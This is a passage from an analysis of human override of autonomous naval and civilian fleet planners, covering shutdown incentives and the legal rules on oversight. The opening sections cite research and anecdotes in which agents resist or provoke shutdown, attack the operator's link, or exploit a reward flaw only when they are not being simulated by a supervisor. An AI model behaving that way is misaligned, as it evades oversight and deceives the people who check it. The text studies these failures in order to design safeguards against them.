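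The override should also stay out of the planner's score. If B's watch is worth 5 points and a recall earns 0, the planner gains by avoiding recalls. If designers give it 6 points for each recall, it gains by provoking them. Thornley proves a general version of this, in which agents that prefer the shutdown button unpressed try to prevent its use, and agents that prefer it pressed try to cause its use. Awarding exactly 5 points would make the planner indifferent, but someone would have to know what the watch would have been worth. It is simpler to leave recalls out of the score. The software can still show the officer how much an override lowers the plan's value, as long as that figure isn't used to train the planner.

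Penalties for bad behaviour are a weaker protection. In Hamilton's story, the penalty for killing the operator only moved the attack to the tower. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a system that maximises a single reward score cannot meet five standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It proposes separate safety scores that rank above the task score, so that no number of task points can justify breaking a safety rule. A hard constraint in a fleet planner works the same way.

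Some researchers have instead trained programs to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this makes the programs perform worse. In one example, pressing a button extends a game and lets the program collect two coins instead of one, but a program trained this way presses it only half the time. A fleet planner shouldn't need to accept worse performance if people can stop its vehicles without its cooperation.

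Engineers can test whether overrides affect what a planner learns. They could train one copy with a simulated officer who often recalls boats and another with an officer who never does, then give both the same situations. If the plans differ consistently, the recalls probably influenced the planner's choices.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that a program is safe. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated each program's behaviour before letting it do the real task. The evolution strategy produced a program that did the task as intended in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward in the real task. Q-learning produced one that tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor consistently caught it and the flaw was obvious.

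## What do laws and military rules require?

Whether anyone has to build these safeguards depends on which rules cover the planner. Lawmakers and defence ministries wrote most of the well-known rules for other things, such as weapons, merchant ships or civilian software.

This section applies each rule to the same hypothetical case. An uncrewed, unarmed boat is escorting a merchant ship through a strait in fog. The planner decides to send the boat to look for a missing yacht instead, and gives the supervising officer 20 seconds to object. The officer doesn't object, so the boat leaves. The merchant ship then hits a fishing boat that the escort's radar would have detected, and a fisherman drowns.

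### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It mainly requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

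The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person has to exercise it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in summer 2026, notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. The time available and the ways the weapon might fail also matter.

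A commander can therefore exercise the judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit. A weapon that can't finish within limits consistent with the commander's intentions must stop or get more input from an operator. Nobody has to approve each use of force. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. CSIS couldn't find the phrase "human in the loop" anywhere in Pentagon policy.

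The definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon comes closest to a veto. It requires that operators be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This test is useful because it ties the time for intervening to the harm rather than to a fixed number of seconds.

The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off, and feedback on what the system is doing. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption relevant to mixed fleets covers operator-supervised weapons that protect an uncrewed vessel against objects, but not against people.

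### Does the directive reach a planner?

The directive almost certainly doesn't apply in the case of the escort boat, because it excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. The second exclusion was added in the 2023 revision. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded unarmed uncrewed platforms but didn't mention systems that aren't weapons, so the revision made it clearer that the directive doesn't cover a stand-alone planner.

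If the boat is armed, it is less certain whether the directive covers the planner. The directive then governs the boat's weapon, but it covers the planner only if the planner is part of the "weapon system". The directive takes that term from the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines it as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue for or against including the planner in that equipment.

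The planner's function probably matters more than its location. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Sending a boat to escort a merchant ship does not identify a target. Software that ranked contacts for an armed boat would come much closer to falling under the directive, because prioritising targets is one of the functions it lists for a semi-autonomous weapon.

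According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders fits in the Pentagon's scheme. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, would settle part of this by treating as a weapon system in its own right software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That wider definition would still exclude a planner that only moves escorts.

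Such a planner could still cause a breach. Commanders may use an armed autonomous boat only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. If officials approved the boat for open water and the planner assigns it to a crowded harbour, the commander is using it outside its approval, even though the planner has selected no target. A hard constraint that keeps the boat out of the harbour would prevent this.

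A planner outside the directive is still subject to the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for AI in general in February 2020. Under these principles, personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, and engineers must make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Somebody in the US Navy would therefore be responsible for sending the escort away, but the principles don't specify who. The principles may also have little effect in practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

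### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text seems to be public, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 wording.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers much more than weapons. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt, which would include a fleet planner, to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed. But it sets no deadline for correction, so a 20-second veto might satisfy it, and so might the power to recall a boat an hour later. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level accountable for obligations about civil liberties and privacy, which don't address collisions at sea.

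Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong protections in the bill, so the bill had presumably not passed by then. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite in 90 days. The human-responsibility clause would still be about the use of force, which no one used against the fisherman.

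### Britain's rule covers the planner

The UK Ministry of Defence has a broader rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, version 1.1 is dated 13 November 2024 and sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal policy that binds the department and the armed forces but isn't an act of Parliament.

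JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it covers the escort planner. The ministry's principles require teams to clearly establish human responsibility for an AI-enabled system and define how people will control it throughout its life. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams refer more serious risks to more senior people for a decision.

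The rule therefore lets the people running each project decide who can intervene and when, but they must decide beforehand. This would help an investigator in the escort case, who could look for the document recording who chose a veto over an approval, set the time limit at 20 seconds and accepted the risk. If there is no such document, the project had already broken the rule when the boat left harbour. JSP 936 doesn't establish that 20 seconds is enough, and because it is internal policy, it probably gives the fisherman's family no grounds to sue.

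### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN aimed for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and Just Security attributes the failure to reach one partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons.

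The experts' draft text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the American phrase with "control" added. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. The group was due to report to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. But it works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement, and several of the governments investing most in these weapons have been reluctant. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic wrote in 2023 that the United States, Britain, China, Russia and others had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty.

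The talks produced non-binding principles, agreed in 2019. One is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Because the talks are about weapons, the principle doesn't cover an escort planner, though its reasoning applies equally well to one.

### Civilian ships and the master's responsibility

The International Maritime Organization has been writing a code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, learn from experience, and then adopt a mandatory one by 2030 that would take effect in January 2032. The code is for cargo ships subject to the main international convention on safety at sea, which excludes warships and cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. Both exclusions apply to the naval escort boat.

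The code is the most definite of these instruments on responsibility. A joint working group of IMO committees agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever its level of autonomy. The master may be ashore but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The group deferred deciding when several masters might share one voyage and when one master might be responsible for several ships.

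The second question is the difficult one for a fleet. Suppose a shipping company runs ten autonomous cargo ships, and its planner diverts one of them after a clerk at the fleet desk lets a 20-second notice expire. Under this approach, the ship's master is responsible but may never have seen the notice. A company that takes the master's role seriously would send the notice to the master and make the planner wait for an answer. But if one master is responsible for all ten ships, divided attention is again a problem.

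The code refers to the means to intervene "when necessary" but does not define when intervention is necessary. It also does not set out how a court should divide the damages between the master, the company and the firm that sold the planner.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rule on overriding software. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

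- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law therefore specifies who oversees (assigned and trained people), what they oversee (any output, and the system itself) and when (throughout its use). A boat that left its escort 20 seconds after a notice might formally pass the fourth test, but a regulator could fairly question whether anyone could oversee it "effectively" at that speed.

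The Act doesn't apply to the navy's planner, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, however, the Act does cover a military system if somebody uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. If a European navy lent its planner to a civilian rescue, the Act could apply during the rescue, and the planner would then need an override that met the civilian standard.

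Most civilian fleet planners aren't clearly high-risk either. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that dispatches emergency first responders or sets their priorities, so it probably covers a coastguard's rescue planner but not a planner that schedules cargo ships. For AI built into marine equipment, Article 14 doesn't apply directly, and the Act leaves the details to the EU's marine equipment rules.

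Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply at the latest from December 2027 for systems on the list and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That would give a coastguard more than a year of extra time to prepare.

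### Who is responsible when the supervisor stays silent?

| Instrument | Does it cover the escort case? | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not if the boat is unarmed | For weapons, whoever authorises, directs or operates them must take appropriate care | Whether silence counts as authorising |
| JSP 936 | Yes, in British service | The project must define responsibility and control in advance | Whether 20 seconds is enough |
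| UN talks | No | Accountability stays with people (non-binding) | Which people |
| Autonomous ships code | Only if the vessel is a large civilian cargo ship | The master is responsible | One master with several ships; how to share damages |
| Article 14 | Only for civilian high-risk planners | Providers must make an override possible | Compensation, and any blame on the supervisor |

None of these instruments deals expressly with a person who could have objected and didn't. They mostly assume that somebody gave an order.

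Responsibility is easier to assign when a person explicitly approves an engagement. After a veto period runs out, the log may show only that nobody pressed a button. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising an engagement that every available report supported. The reports were wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision, and the responsibility for it, were Ramos's own.

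A Pentagon official told reporters in June 2026 that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That doesn't settle whether responsibility falls on a lieutenant who missed a notice or the captain who approved a planner that acts unless someone objects.

Rules requiring human approval have to account for how much time the person has. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing where witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene. They were concerned with targeting, but the same problem applies to fleet planning. The German pilots needed about that long to correct one mistake, even with software helping.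 If three 20-second notices arrive together, the officer has less than seven seconds for each.

A sensible rule would therefore hold the supervisor responsible only if the notice appeared on the screen and the supervisor had the time, information and authority to stop the change. An officer who read the notice, knew about the fog and the fishing boats, and let the escort go anyway has made a decision and is responsible for it, even if they said nothing. If the officer was busy recalling a helicopter, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave one person both jobs. If the notice said only "boat reassigned, score +1", without mentioning that the merchant ship would be alone, the designers bear much of the responsibility.

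In every version, somebody chose to let the planner take an escort away without approval. That person had weeks to think about it, rather than 20 seconds, and seems the natural person for an inquiry to question first. The merchant ship's master would also face questions, because the international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, even when it has an escort.

Just Security points to a related gap for weapons. If a commander approves a drone attack on a group that scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible for what the drones do next. As with the veto, the machine acted in a different situation from the one the person had made a decision about.

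### Too vague, or too restrictive?

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised American directive a missed opportunity because it repeated the 2012 phrase about appropriate levels of judgment without clarifying it. A joint review by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic concluded that the directive could promote the development of autonomous weapons instead of controlling it. Such critics also object to the waivers and to how little the public learns about them. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, draft statutory text listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would address the last complaint by requiring the defence secretary to give notice of waivers.

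Defenders of the directive usually answer the charge that it is vague by saying that no single level of control could suit every weapon. A rule that a person must approve each action would be easy to follow with a slow patrol boat but useless against a salvo of missiles. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon but "lays out requirements". On this view, the requirements that matter are testing, training and senior reviews.

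That is a fair reason to use a vague phrase in a general rule, but each programme needs something more specific, because someone eventually has to program a veto period and "appropriate" does not specify how long it should be. The general rule could stay flexible and still require each programme to state its veto period and show, in tests with trained crews and planted errors, that people catch bad plans within it.

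Other critics find the requirements too heavy. In the June memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and warns that competitors are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. NPR reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI. The concern about speed has some merit, because a boat's software will be out of date if the navy needs years of reviews before it can update it.

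Horowitz's point also works against these critics, since a directive that bans nothing and exempts many defensive and semi-autonomous weapons from senior review is not much of a barrier. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, feared that a rapid update would compress testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. The questions his office published included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American service members. That objection is practical after the Patriot losses, because such checks often protect one's own forces.

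Ramos opposes taking people out of lethal decisions but would allow autonomous weapons more freedom at sea than on land. Ramos concedes that they may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where fighters hide among civilians. A strait full of fishing boats in fog is more like close ground combat than the open ocean.

In the United States, the directive doesn't cover planners that only assign tasks, so the complaint that it restricts them is hard to defend. If the Navy is slow to adopt an escort planner, there must be another cause, perhaps procurement or the crews' doubts about whether the planner works.
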